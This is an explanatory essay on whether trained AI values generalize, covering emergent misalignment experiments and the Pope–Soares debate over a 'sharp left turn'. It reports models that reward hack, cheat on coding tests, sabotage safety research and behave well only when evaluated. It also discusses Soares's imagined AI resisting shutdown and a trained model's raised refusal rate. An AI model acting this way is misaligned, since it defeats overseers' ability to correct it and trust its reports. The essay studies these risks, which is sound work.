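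One reply is that gradient descent also has a simplicity bias, so it might find "be honest" before a long list of occasions for lying. Yudkowsky and Soares think this bias is much weaker than evolution's, but nobody knows exactly how strong it is. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) finds some indications that modern networks favour functions that a short computer program could express, but leaves open whether the bias extends to all short programs and how it affects practical training methods.

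A rough principle from data compression theory suggests that training would overcome a bias of this kind when a more complicated rule saves more bits in describing the training data than it adds to the description of the network. Suppose the exception "unless nobody will find out" adds 1,000 bits and saves a hundredth of a bit per example. The savings match the added bits after 100,000 examples, which is a small number in AI training. If the exception never improves the fit, it saves no bits and never meets this condition, however much capacity the network has.

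The training data therefore matter. Suppose human raters grade a million answers and prefer a flattering falsehood to the truth in 2% of cases. A network that always tells the truth will get 20,000 answers "wrong", while one that says whatever the raters will approve of can get all million "right". Even a strong simplicity bias could favour the second network. With perfect raters, the two policies would produce the same answers in training, and honesty might be simpler because it doesn't require predicting anyone's approval.

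A similar dispute occurs in online debates about AI risk. Some people argue that training is unlikely to produce good values because a vast number of networks would pass the same tests. Critics reply that counting networks this way leaves out simplicity bias. Defenders of the argument answer that the simplest function that fits the data may still be undesirable. Both points are correct, so the question is which simple rule the data support, rather than how many networks would pass.

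### Does knowing what honesty is make a model honest?

A second reply is that language models are first trained on human text. People often write about honesty, so a model has probably learned a compact concept of it before post-training begins. Post-training would only have to connect the model's behaviour to this concept, which could take much less information than teaching honesty from scratch.

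*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives some evidence that the concept of honesty is compact. Training Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, further on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, an honesty test, from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers had already found a direction in the original model's internal activity that corresponded to honesty. Shifting the altered model's activity along this direction, a technique called steering, raised its MASK score to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another, both above its original score.

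One direction could therefore change honesty across many questions, even after the harmful training. But the rate of misaligned answers fell only to between 20% and 25%, so restoring honesty repaired only part of the damage. The original model scored only 56.3% even though it already contained the direction, which shows that a model can represent honesty compactly without being especially honest.

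In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish predicting how people behave from being like them. They imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She could become very good at it without getting drunk, and getting drunk would make her predictions worse because she would confuse one drinker with another. They conclude that learning to predict kind or honest people does not by itself make a model kind or honest, and that good behaviour produced from such predictions would be a performance.

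The actress analogy is a good argument against the idea that pretraining alone gives a model human values, since a model that can predict both honest people and liars can't have the values of all of them. It is less convincing about post-training, which repeatedly rewards one kind of behaviour. The actress had her own personality and wishes before she entered the bar, and she keeps them after the performance. A network starts from random weights, so any aims behind its performance would also have to come from training.

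*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a different view, proposed by Marks and colleagues, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If the assistant's traits control what the model does, then changing a trait should change its behaviour in many situations at once. This predicts broad generalization of both good and bad traits. It doesn't establish that the model contains nothing beyond the selected character, which Yudkowsky and Soares dispute. They compare whatever produces the character to an actress playing a role, and say that anyone who expects the actress to come to resemble her role needs a further argument.

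### Rewarding honesty itself

Natural selection favored honesty only where being honest helped produce offspring. Developers can reward honest answers directly, in millions of situations, including some in which a lie would have been convenient. This seems a large advantage over evolution.

But someone or something has to judge which answers are honest. If the judge can't detect a particular lie, training may reward it, and the model is then like the child whose parents never noticed the missing cookie. Yudkowsky told Alexander that nearly all the difficulties of aligning AI by current methods arise because developers can't measure exactly what they want and can't train in the conditions where they most need the system to behave well.

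He illustrated the reverse case with Minecraft. Suppose a program can detect every achievement in the game, the score includes everything the designers want, and the AI will only play under the same conditions as in training. Any tendency that works against the score will then show up during training, and gradient descent can remove it. He expected a network trained this way for long enough to play as intended, although its internal workings would be very different from an evolved animal's. The disagreement about honesty therefore concerns situations that training does not cover or that the judge cannot check.

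Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested how far directly rewarded values generalize. They defined fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and created realistic conversations in twelve fields, such as medicine, law and business, that called for these traits. They devoted 95% of one model's reinforcement learning to ordinary tasks and 5% to these conversations, where it was rewarded for showing the traits. They trained a comparison model with the same amount of computation on ordinary tasks alone.

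The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests that others had built independently, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and declined by a statistically significant amount on 3. In a stricter experiment, all the special conversations were about health, and the resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On one test, which uses programming tasks that the model can complete only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

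The improvements depended on rewarding the traits. Seven of the ten representative tests improved significantly when Jagadeesh and colleagues did so, but none did when they used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead. The trained model refused more requests in the alignment tests (23.9% against 13.2%), but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when they counted only the answers in which neither model refused.

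These results favour the view that training can produce general values, but a model might instead have learned "don't get caught", meaning that it recognises tests and behaves well in them. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked for this with sixteen tests based on real conversations with users. The trained model did better on fourteen of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. They acknowledge that awareness of being tested could still contribute.

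### When narrow training spreads

Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models (trained finished models further) on a narrow set of examples to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly in situations unrelated to programming, such as by giving harmful advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Jagadeesh and colleagues produced it by fine-tuning two models to give wrong or unsafe answers to health questions. One model had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and they had already trained the other on beneficial traits. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

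| Test | Fall without earlier reinforcement learning | Fall after training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The first model was damaged at least as much outside medicine as within it. The second model learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily but changed much less elsewhere. Its earlier training on beneficial traits may have protected it, but the comparison model had not had any reinforcement learning, so any long period of it might have had the same effect.

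The effects of training on bad medical advice spread well beyond medicine, so gradient descent seems to have changed something that many situations share rather than simply adding a separate pattern. Soligo, Turner and colleagues have studied why models learn such a general change more easily than a narrow one. A plausible reason is that "give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else", and training on the medical examples never penalises the simpler rule for being too broad.

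How widely a trained behaviour spreads also depends on what the model has already learned. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models on artificial tasks in five subject areas, then taught them bad behaviour in one area. The behaviour spread more widely on tasks the models had originally learned well than on tasks that had been hard for them. This may be because a model uses the same internal mechanisms for a well-learned task in every subject, so a change made in one subject affects the others.

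Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured the spread more exactly. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports, then asked them about other subjects, including cooking, do-it-yourself repairs and computer security. Another language model judged the answers. If p is the rate of unsafe answers in the subject used for training and q is the rate in another subject, the results lay close to a line

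Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For illustration, take α = −0.5 and β = 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would then give unsafe advice in the other subject 31% of the time. If the medical rate rises to 90%, the other rate rises to 61%.

For each pair of subjects, models from different companies followed roughly the same line. In the main comparison, which covered both unsafe advice and excessive flattery, the line explained at least 90% of the variation for each of the 14 pairs. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were less accurate, especially for unsafe advice. Flattery spread almost completely, occurring at similar rates in the subjects used for training and in the others.

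Mukherjee and colleagues also varied how tightly they limited training's changes to the model. They used low-rank adaptation, which limits the number of adjustable values, and weight decay, which penalizes large weights. If tighter limits force training to find more general rules, the limited models should have shown more spread for the same amount of learning, and so steeper lines. Their slopes hardly changed. For the largest model, the slopes under low-rank and full training differed by at most 0.13 in each of the five unfamiliar subjects.

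This is some evidence against the idea that a narrow channel makes trained values more general, but the channel was not very narrow. Even the smallest low-rank additions to models of this size have millions of trainable parameters. The low-rank limit also applies only to fine-tuning, and the rest of the network keeps everything it learned in pretraining, whereas a genome limits the whole brain.

The choice of layers to change had a larger effect. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself repairs, the slope was 0.63 if they changed only the first three layers and 0.37 if they changed only the last three. Changing the later layers gave a shallower slope in all ten pairs of subjects for unsafe advice. Two networks with equally direct training can therefore generalize the same behaviour to different extents.

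Good behaviour can spread from narrow examples too. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and taught it to handle two kinds of harmful request, those involving harassment and illegal acts. The model then behaved more safely in categories the researchers had removed from the training data.

### When training stays in its context

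In other experiments, trained values did not carry over to new settings. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. As Jagadeesh and colleagues recount, at about the time the models learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of safety training that uses people's ratings as the reward, only partly corrected the misaligned model. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), the model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to take actions over many steps.

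A model's inputs differ greatly between chat, where it answers a person, and agentic tasks, where it may read files, run programs and receive their output. *Questionnaire Responses* points out that safety training in chat assumes good behaviour will carry over to agentic tasks, and that nobody knows how much behaviour differs between the two settings for various amounts of training. A model that behaves well only in chat has learned something like "behave well in conversations of this kind". This may just be the rule that the examples taught, and need not involve any intention to deceive.

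In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that safe behaviour can be inherently harder to generalize than competence. They trained networks to imitate two teachers. Both teachers carried out the task, but only one observed safety requirements. They then measured how much each network's actions differed from its teacher's, on training tasks and on new ones.

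| Network's task | Teacher | Error on practised tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a simulated drone | ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| | avoids dangerous areas | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| | copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Managing customer records | ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| | observes safety requirements | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The drone example shows why this might happen. Without obstacles, moving the destination slightly to the right changes the best route only slightly. If a dangerous area lies between the drone and its destination, the same small move may make it better to fly around the other side. The network then has to learn a more complicated relationship between the task and the right action, so it learns less about other tasks from examples of a few. Slutzky and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple class of control problems under certain technical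 conditions.

Their result weakens the hope that good behaviour will always be the simple solution. "Don't harm anyone" is short in English, but carrying it out can require different actions in situations that look almost the same. The result is limited, though, because the model that managed customer records had only about a billion weights and all the networks learned by imitation, with no reward for safety itself. Performance was also measured by how closely the networks copied the teacher, not by how often they caused harm.

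There is also evidence that safety training can carry over from chat to action. *SIGMA* (2026) generates difficult dilemmas from a written description of how a model should behave, and trains the model on conversations with a single question and answer. These models behaved more safely in agentic tasks with many steps, and did better than models trained with two established methods, so the difference between chat and agentic behaviour is not inevitable. Another approach is to train for safety in the agentic setting from the start. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), the effects of this training lasted through later training for helpfulness.

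Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied what makes a trained behaviour spread or stay where it is. They varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. They took two models, four behaviours and fifteen system prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each combination, 120 in all. The behaviours included flattery, reward hacking and mentioning goblins. For each copy they calculated

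narrowness = rate of the behaviour under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts.

A behaviour that appears 90% of the time under the training prompt has a narrowness of 10 points if it appears 80% of the time elsewhere, and 85 points if it appears 5% of the time elsewhere.

Behaviours spread widely to other prompts when the training prompt was something like "You are a helpful assistant", but often stayed confined to the training prompt when it described an unusual character. Before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues had measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal activity compared with having no special prompt. The larger this change, the less the learned behaviour tended to spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. Their explanation is that a default character influences the model under every prompt, so training affects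 behaviour everywhere when it changes that character but not when it changes only an unusual one.

To test the explanation, the researchers first trained the model to respond to a prompt for a playful character as it normally would without that prompt. They then taught it a behaviour under the same prompt. The narrowness of flattery fell from 26 points to 5.6, and that of reward hacking from 18.5 to about zero. They also prevented the spread by adding a penalty to reinforcement learning for departing from a chosen reference character. Without the penalty, the model hacked rewards in 42% to 55% of cases. With it, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

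All these networks learned by gradient descent, without a genome, yet some of their trained values generalized very broadly and others very narrowly. The lack of a genomic bottleneck therefore does not determine how broadly a trained value generalizes. The experiments count against a strong version of the honesty argument, which holds that gradient descent normally builds good behaviour out of separate patterns for separate situations. They are compatible with a weaker version, which holds that a network can behave well in the situations its developers have checked and badly in others. None of the experiments compared networks with people, who can also be honest with friends and dishonest with strangers.

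### What a controlled comparison would test

To test the honesty argument, researchers could train two networks of the same size on the same examples to report honestly. They would adjust one network's weights directly and use a small code to generate the other's. During training, a judge would catch every lie. The researchers would then put both networks in unfamiliar situations where a lie would earn more reward and the judge could not detect it. To separate honesty from ignorance, they would also have to check that each network knew the truth and could tell that the judge did not.

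If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the network with the small code should stay honest more often, because it would have less room for exceptions. The advantage should be greatest if both networks first learned to seem honest while they were still too weak to judge when a lie was safe. It should shrink if they could already judge this well, because a small code might then have room for the exception too. The simulated HalfCheetah that ran normally after compression is weak evidence for their argument, but that experiment involved very few networks and no deception.

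People who think gradient descent can instil general values would expect the two networks to differ little, provided that both already had a concept of honesty and trained on sufficiently varied examples. They would expect the choice of examples and the judge's accuracy to matter much more than the size of the code. If the judge sometimes rewarded convincing falsehoods, the small code might even do worse, because "say what the judge will accept" could be the shortest rule that fits.

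The full comparison is hard to run with language models because a genome-sized code would probably be too small to hold most of what a large model learns from human text. A more practical version would start with one pretrained model and limit only the post-training. Reinforcement learning has improved a model's mathematics by changing as few as 13 numbers, so researchers could try to teach honesty through a similarly small change and compare the result with full training. This limit would be far tighter than the one in Mukherjee and colleagues' low-rank training, but the limited and fully trained versions would both still inherit billions of directly trained weights.

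## Does the evolution analogy still support a sharp left turn in AI?

Tests on today's models show how trained values generalize at current levels of ability, but the sharp left turn is a prediction about what happens when ability increases greatly. Nate Soares, who described it in a 2022 essay, expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and so to threaten the whole world. It would not need training in its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without being selected over generations for skill at rocket engineering. He expects the good behaviour its developers trained into it to break down at the same time.

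The prediction combines three claims:

1. An AI's capabilities will at some point jump suddenly.
2. They will generalize further than its alignment does.
3. The AI will end up with goals other than its training objective.

Soares draws on human evolution for all three claims. His evidence for the first is that other animals improved slowly, and then humans with machines far surpassed them in flying speed, altitude and carrying capacity. The evidence for the second and third concerns inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting the copies that its relatives carry. Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, and both lead to offspring. Humans, unlike apes, can reason about fitness, but they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms, which prevent pregnancy.

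An AI could take a sharp left turn without redesigning itself. Soares has in mind the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack, and humans outdid other animals without being able to rewrite their own brains.

### Learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. His argument has five steps:

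1. Animals learn throughout their lives, and the brains of one generation make many billions of small changes.
2. When the animals die, this learning disappears. Only a slight shift in the mix of genes reaches the next generation.
3. Human culture opened a new channel, through which people could pass on part of what they had learned.
4. Learning within a lifetime is much faster than natural selection, so progress leapt once the results could accumulate.
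5. AI training already stores what it learns, so there is no similar gap to close.

The second step involves both the genomic bottleneck and the slowness of selection. Pope estimates the gap in speed between learning and selection by supposing a brain makes two changes per second. Over a 20-year generation, that is about 1.2 billion changes, while natural selection makes one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

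This estimate assumes that one change in one brain is worth at least one generation of selection, which nobody has measured. The result is still plausible. If selection adds 5 bits per generation, a rate 100,000 times higher is 500,000 bits per generation, or about 10,000 words of English text, which is less than any human society teaches its children.

Unlike evolution, AI developers put most of their computation into one large training run and keep the resulting weights. They don't divide it among millions of small networks, let each one learn for a while and then delete them all. Developers do experiment with small models first, but those experiments use little computation. Pope cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which describes predicting some aspects of the model's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

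Companies often train a new model from random weights, which discards the old model's training. Pope argues that this loses little, because each leading model uses several times as much computation as the last. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used 1/10 + 1/100 + … = 1/9 as much as the newest. Perfect reuse would then save about 11% of the new model's computation, a far smaller gain than the one from culture.

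Pope's fifth step is less secure for models after deployment. A user can explain something new to a language model, open a new conversation and find that the model no longer knows it. One critic gave this as a sign that current AI learns very inefficiently. It also resembles the loss in Pope's second step, since what the model learned disappears. Developers can keep some of it by training later models on records of conversations. But a system that retained useful lessons from millions of conversations as they happened might improve quickly, and Pope's comparison of training budgets doesn't show how much it would improve.

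### What happened with culture?

The same critic disputed the history, noting that other animals also pass on more than genes. Parents teach their young or let them imitate, mothers influence their offspring through hormones before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. About 10% of neurons in two areas of the monkey cortex are "mirror neurons", which are well suited to imitation because they respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it watches another animal make it. If passing on learning brought such enormous gains, and monkeys already had a way to do it, it is strange that they did not make the leap long before humans.

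The critic suggests that culture may have taken off because ideas began to evolve in their own right. An idea spreads when each person who has it passes it to more than one other person on average. Suppose that 1,000 people know a technique, and each person who learns it teaches it to an average of 0.9 others. The fiftieth round of teaching reaches only about 5 people. If the average is 1.1 instead, the fiftieth round reaches about 117,000. Slightly better teaching, or a slightly more useful technique, can therefore determine whether the technique dies out or spreads widely.

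The critic argues that progress can leap without a wider channel between generations. In the critic's thought experiment, human ancestors can already copy one another well enough and lack only a particular 128-bit spell that raises their fitness by 50%. Progress jumps when somebody happens to find the spell. Such a world is more prone to sudden change than one in which the channel gradually widens.

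A reader defended Pope by pointing out that other animals' ways of passing on learning are weaker than speech. A dam shelters young beavers, but they don't learn from it how to build a better one. An animal that imitates another learns what to do but not why it works. Pope's second step would then need only a small correction to say that other animals pass on some learning but don't keep improving it from one generation to the next. This correction seems reasonable, but it leaves open why improvements began to accumulate in humans, and whether something similar could happen among AI systems that exchange their results.

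Another critic objected more generally that if civilisation had developed smoothly over millions of years, and people had consciously maximised their genetic fitness, it would be crazy not to treat that as evidence against a sharp left turn. By the same reasoning, what actually happened must be some evidence for one.

Pope's answer turns on how likely the human leap would have been if learning systems had no general tendency to make such leaps. Suppose someone starts out 30% confident that there is such a tendency, and that the tendency would have made the human leap certain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives these results:

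| Chance of the human leap without a general tendency | Confidence in the tendency after learning of the leap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 100% | 30% |

Pope puts the chance close to 100%, because he thinks culture was enough to produce the leap. If so, we learn nothing new about AI from the leap. The critic conceded that if known causes fully determined the human leap, people should discuss those causes instead of citing evolution. But the doubts about culture are a reason to choose a figure somewhat below 100%. At 90%, the human example is still slight evidence for a general tendency.

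### Learning without a supply of examples

According to Pope, an AI developer who wanted to reproduce the human leap would have to build a learner whose own rewards do not refer to human goals, give it about a billion times as much computation as the process that shapes it, and let it run without supervision. He considers this absurd even for someone who cares only about capabilities.

Byrnes, who compares the genome with the code that trains a network, replied that the AI industry as a whole comes fairly close. Every training run produces a new learner, and some learners are trained on rewards unrelated to human values. Companies copy whichever methods score best, a form of selection that uses far less computation than the runs. Some developers probably wait until training ends to test a model thoroughly for safety.

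Pope objected that no company will suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times as much computation as every company before it. Byrnes, who had not claimed otherwise, argued that a single training run could bring important new abilities for other reasons, such as a better algorithm. Pope agreed that this was a more likely source of sudden jumps, but said it was not the mechanism behind the human leap. By then they disagreed more about whether evolution was any guide to a jump in AI than about whether one could happen.

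In a 2025 review of the debate, Byrnes bases the case for a sharp left turn on autonomous learning instead of evolution. An autonomous learner improves by working things out and trying them, without people supplying examples of the right answer. Humans learn this way, and so did AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. In his 2023 exchange with Pope, Byrnes said that language models could not yet learn this way but future systems probably would.

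Pope has described how such learning could work in a language model and what would limit it. The model produces many attempts at a task. A checker, which might be a person, another model or a program that runs the model's code, selects the good ones. The model trains on these, produces better attempts and repeats the process. Progress lasts as long as the checker can tell better attempts from worse ones.

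Even a small error rate in the checker can make much of the new training data wrong. Suppose a model solves 1% of the problems it attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 10 are right and 990 are wrong. A perfect checker selects only the 10. A checker that accepts all the right answers but also 1% of the wrong ones lets through about 10 of each, so about half of the new training data is wrong.

Autonomous learning should therefore go furthest in board games, where the rules determine who won, and in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof. Pope thinks most important subjects lack a quick and reliable test, for example of which scientific theory or engineering design is better. People often settle such questions by experiment, which takes time. That is a good reason to expect slower progress in biology than in chess, but not a firm limit, since an AI might also become better at checking.

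### AI that does AI research

Pope thinks AI could still progress rapidly in two ways. AI systems could seek out their own new training data, for instance by gathering and analysing biological data much faster than human scientists do. They could also contribute to AI research, so that better systems help build still better ones. Progress might then speed up sharply around the time AI systems contribute more to that research than humans do.

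The second route has advanced a long way since he wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the test fifteen months later. The paper also cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours.

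In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. It had not found a sustained twofold acceleration. The 26% is a rough indication, because Anthropic was measuring its own work and used its own models to make the ratings.

The two findings are easier to reconcile with a formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

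overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].

If AI makes half of the work ten times faster, the work as a whole gets only 1.8 times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports this effect at Anthropic, where Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

In the extreme case, in which AI does its share in no time at all, the speed-up is 1/(1 − p).

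| Share of the work that takes no time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The share of work that Claude leads is not a share of working time, and Claude also helps with work that people lead. Still, the first row shows why a 26% share need not double the pace of research. The later rows show that a steady increase in automation could have modest effects for a long time and then very large ones. Experiments that take a fixed time would limit these effects, because AI does not speed them up.

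METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6, makes a similar point. It criticises Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it. METR also warns that well-calibrated survey answers to such questions are hard to get.

Pope expects either route to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither would suddenly introduce a learning process many times faster than any before it. One of his critics replied that if many copies of an AI could do human researchers' work at computer speed, research would speed up by orders of magnitude, and AI might become vastly superhuman within a few years. That seems possible, but it is an argument about automated research, and it would be equally strong if humans had evolved gradually.

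Pope added that a sharp left turn requires alignment to fail, as well as fast progress. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and did not expect any of the advances to ruin any of the techniques. For example, developers who know how to train a model on human feedback could still do so after changing the ratio of data to weights. A new network design might require some adjustment. The main exception was research on networks' internal workings, which may need different methods for each design. He recommended choosing pairs of advances and techniques at random and measuring how much the advance weakens the technique.

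This evidence comes from models of broadly similar ability. Soares predicts that alignment techniques will appear to work until an AI becomes much more capable, so success before that point is only weak evidence against his view. He acknowledges that this is inconvenient, because sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late. He also says in advance that a model's good answers to moral questions would not reassure him. A better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might an AI that passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. He does not say which thresholds, so the prediction is hard to test.

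### Why capabilities might go further

Soares also explains the second claim without relying on evolution. He thinks very different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done. Someone who learns to add by counting apples can also add coins, because the same arithmetic applies to both. Learning systems therefore tend to become generally competent from many starting points. But he argues that nothing similar moves their goals towards what humans want, since accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal.

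He illustrates this with an imaginary company that trains an AI in games and simulations to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft. All of this works until the AI becomes far more capable. The training that stopped it from persuading itself that bad situations were unlikely still works, because accurate beliefs are generally useful, but the training that made it accept shutdown fails, because it can't achieve its goals once someone switches it off.

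The world often exposes mistakes about facts without anyone's help, but it does not correct goals in the same way. An engineer who has a false belief about steel may learn of the mistake when a bridge falls down, but wanting to build bridges for a bad reason does not make them any more likely to fall.

But developers do correct an AI during training, and they can keep correcting it as it becomes more capable. Soares grants that people have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee problems and adjust the training. The asymmetry matters most where developers can't recognise bad behaviour. Soares's example also assumes that the AI's acceptance of shutdown is a separate habit rather than part of what it cares about. Experiments don't support that assumption in general, since some trained values spread to many situations while others stayed limited to the situations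 they were trained in.

Pope rejects the idea that general ability appears suddenly. He argues that human abilities grew enormously while human brains changed very little, because each generation could learn from more knowledge, which people extended from one subject to the next, including through science. If that is right, an AI should not become good at everything at once unless its training data also expand to cover everything. However, language models already train on text from most fields of human knowledge, so much of that expansion has already happened for them.

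The human record is mixed evidence for the second claim. Evolution kept the behaviour of other species fairly close to what helps them reproduce, and humans, the species with the most general intelligence, are the great exception. But the divergence came late. Yudkowsky writes that it began with a burst of advanced technology that included contraception. Farming had come earlier, some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human abilities, and had not started it. Until that burst, greater ability had not led people to abandon reproduction, and there are now billions of them.

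### Was fitness ever the target?

The third claim depends on what evolution selected for. One critic argues that evolution selected for particular traits rather than for fitness itself, which is a measure of how strongly it selected for them.

The critic's example is a breeder who wants light-coloured moths. Each moth has two copies of a colour gene that comes in a light form and a dark form. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder thinks all the moths with two light copies look light enough to breed, along with three-quarters of the mixed ones and half of those with two dark copies. Each of these moths contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation.

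| Form of the gene | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 120 | 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 |

The breeder was choosing light moths, so it would be odd to say the aim was to produce fit ones. The light form has the higher fitness, but so would any other form the breeder had preferred. In nature, birds affected which form was fitter by eating the moths that were easier to see. When soot blackened some English cities, dark moths were harder to see and became common, and when the air became cleaner, the light ones returned. Because the favoured trait kept changing, the critic sees no single goal that moths could have adopted or missed.

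A commenter accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. A breeder chooses a colour and that choice determines fitness, whereas in nature nobody chooses, and dark moths spread because they survive and reproduce. Colours change over time, but survival and reproduction always matter, so it is reasonable, if loose, to call them the target.

The critic also thinks contraception changed less than the argument assumes. People limited their families long before modern contraceptives. In one study of the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom small children are a burden, generally have fewer children than farmers, who can put them to work. Most people still want children. In a 2022 study, only 22% of those polled neither had nor wanted any. Selection gave humans a mixture of desires and a way of weighing them as circumstances change, and people still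 act on that mixture. An AI trained towards one constant goal would have no rival desires, so it might stay closer to its goal than humans did.

The commenter agreed with most of these facts but did not find them reassuring. The argument about AI requires only that drives persist while their consequences change. In many countries, desires that once produced plenty of surviving children now produce too few to maintain the population. The more abstract a drive is, the more the resulting behaviour can change. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people with the same curiosity, altruism and fear of death as their ancestors eventually set up laboratories and international organisations and eradicated smallpox. An AI's drives could also stay the same and lead to completely unfamiliar actions, which might be much less welcome than eradicating a disease.

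In reply, the critic distinguished two versions of the argument. The weak version is that behaviour trained in one setting may change by some unknown amount in another. The strong version is that human evolution shows a trained system will depart from its objective almost beyond recognition. The critic accepted the weak version but rejected the strong one, partly because people of the distant past would have understood the wish to cure a disease or to reach the moon first. The commenter thought the weak version was enough to cause concern, and it is. But it doesn't support Soares's claim that the failure of alignment is predictable, because it gives no reason to think failure is more likely than success.

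### What a developer can and can't choose

Evolution could not give an animal the explicit goal of spreading its genes, and a larger genome would not have changed that. A genome can't attach a drive to a concept if it's unpredictable where in the brain the concept will form, and for most of evolutionary history no brain could form a concept of fitness. Another commenter pointed out that a dragonfly's brain is too small to understand fitness, and that even humans would probably have left fewer descendants by calculating it than by following simpler drives.

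AI developers have real advantages over natural selection. A language model may already have a concept of honesty when post-training starts, and developers can reward honest answers directly. Pope also argues that "white-box" optimization, which uses a network's internal numbers as gradient descent does, controls the result better than a "black-box" search, even if the developer doesn't understand how the network works.

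Better control over behaviour in training still doesn't determine which goal produces that behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze and always put the cheese in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse kept going to the upper right. The rewards had been correct every time, but "go to the cheese" and "go to the upper right" had earned the same rewards, so nothing in the training favoured the goal the researchers intended.

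Pope considers the mouse fairly consistent because it kept doing what training had reinforced. In simple policy gradient methods, the reward only sets how strongly an update reinforces the actions the network has just taken. He therefore recommends predicting a network's behaviour from those actions rather than from the goal its designers intended. That works well for a mouse in a maze, but for a large model, developers would have to know which features of millions of situations it had learned to respond to. They could vary those features in training, just as they could put the cheese in different places, but only if they thought of the differences in advance.

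Pope does not count modern humans as an example of this problem. The mouse was a single trained network in a new situation, whereas a person born today is a new learner whose brain develops in modern surroundings. Ancestral and modern people are therefore more like two networks trained on different data. People like ice cream, for instance, because they have eaten it and their reward circuits responded. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, which he admits is not easy.

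One of Pope's critics was not much reassured by this, because it makes an AI's values depend on the details of its data and rewards, which developers keep changing. Pope's distinction is correct, and it makes the mouse better evidence than condoms for the third claim, though the mouse evidence has nothing to do with genomes.

### What remains of each claim

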